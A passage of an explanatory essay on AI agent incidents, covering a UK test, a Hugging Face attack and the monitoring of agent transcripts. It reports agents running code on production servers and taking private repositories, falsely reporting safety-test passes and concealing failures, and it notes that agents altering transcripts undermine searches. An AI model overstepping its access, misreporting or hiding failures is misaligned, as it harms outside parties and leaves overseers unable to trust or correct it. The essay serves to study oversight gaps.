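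Downstream defences stopped the malicious code in the UK test. The maintainer refused it, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it in an isolated environment. But UK AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. Downstream defences also limited the attack at Hugging Face, but only after the agents had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

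Those defences also work only against what reaches them. A software project can reject bad code, but outsiders receive nothing to inspect when an agent falsely reports that it passed an internal safety test. The developer would have to discover that the report was false, perhaps after relying on it to release a model. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore more convincing for attacks on outsiders than for deception that stays inside the developer's systems.

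### Concealment that nobody has found

A more basic reason not to take comfort from either incident is that people know about them because they did not stay hidden. Suppose agents conceal 100 failures, and operators find five of them after an average of three days. Someone who saw only those five would conclude that concealment lasts about three days, while the other 95 continued unnoticed. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning that "might be the last one we get".

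Developers have since disclosed more cases. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents*, reports that models had hidden mistakes or broken rules. The two July incidents were therefore not the only ones, but the new cases are a biased sample in the same way, because they include only failures that somebody found.

Searching old records without waiting for an alarm partly addresses this problem. The UK institute has scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real systems during tests. In August, while gathering material for METR, the company found a set of transcripts that the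 scan had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The scan missed it because the search was incomplete, not because the model had falsified a record.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring about obvious cases, but finding all four is weak evidence that the search catches most such incidents. A search that catches only half of them would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so a search that finds one may be more likely to find the rest. A search of transcripts is least reliable when an agent has altered the transcripts.

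None of this is evidence that many concealed failures exist. If a search finds no failures, how reassuring that is depends on how good the search was, as with Microsoft's search for attacks on Copilot. Testers can measure this by planting failures and checking how many the search finds. Outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company has since expanded the system described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).
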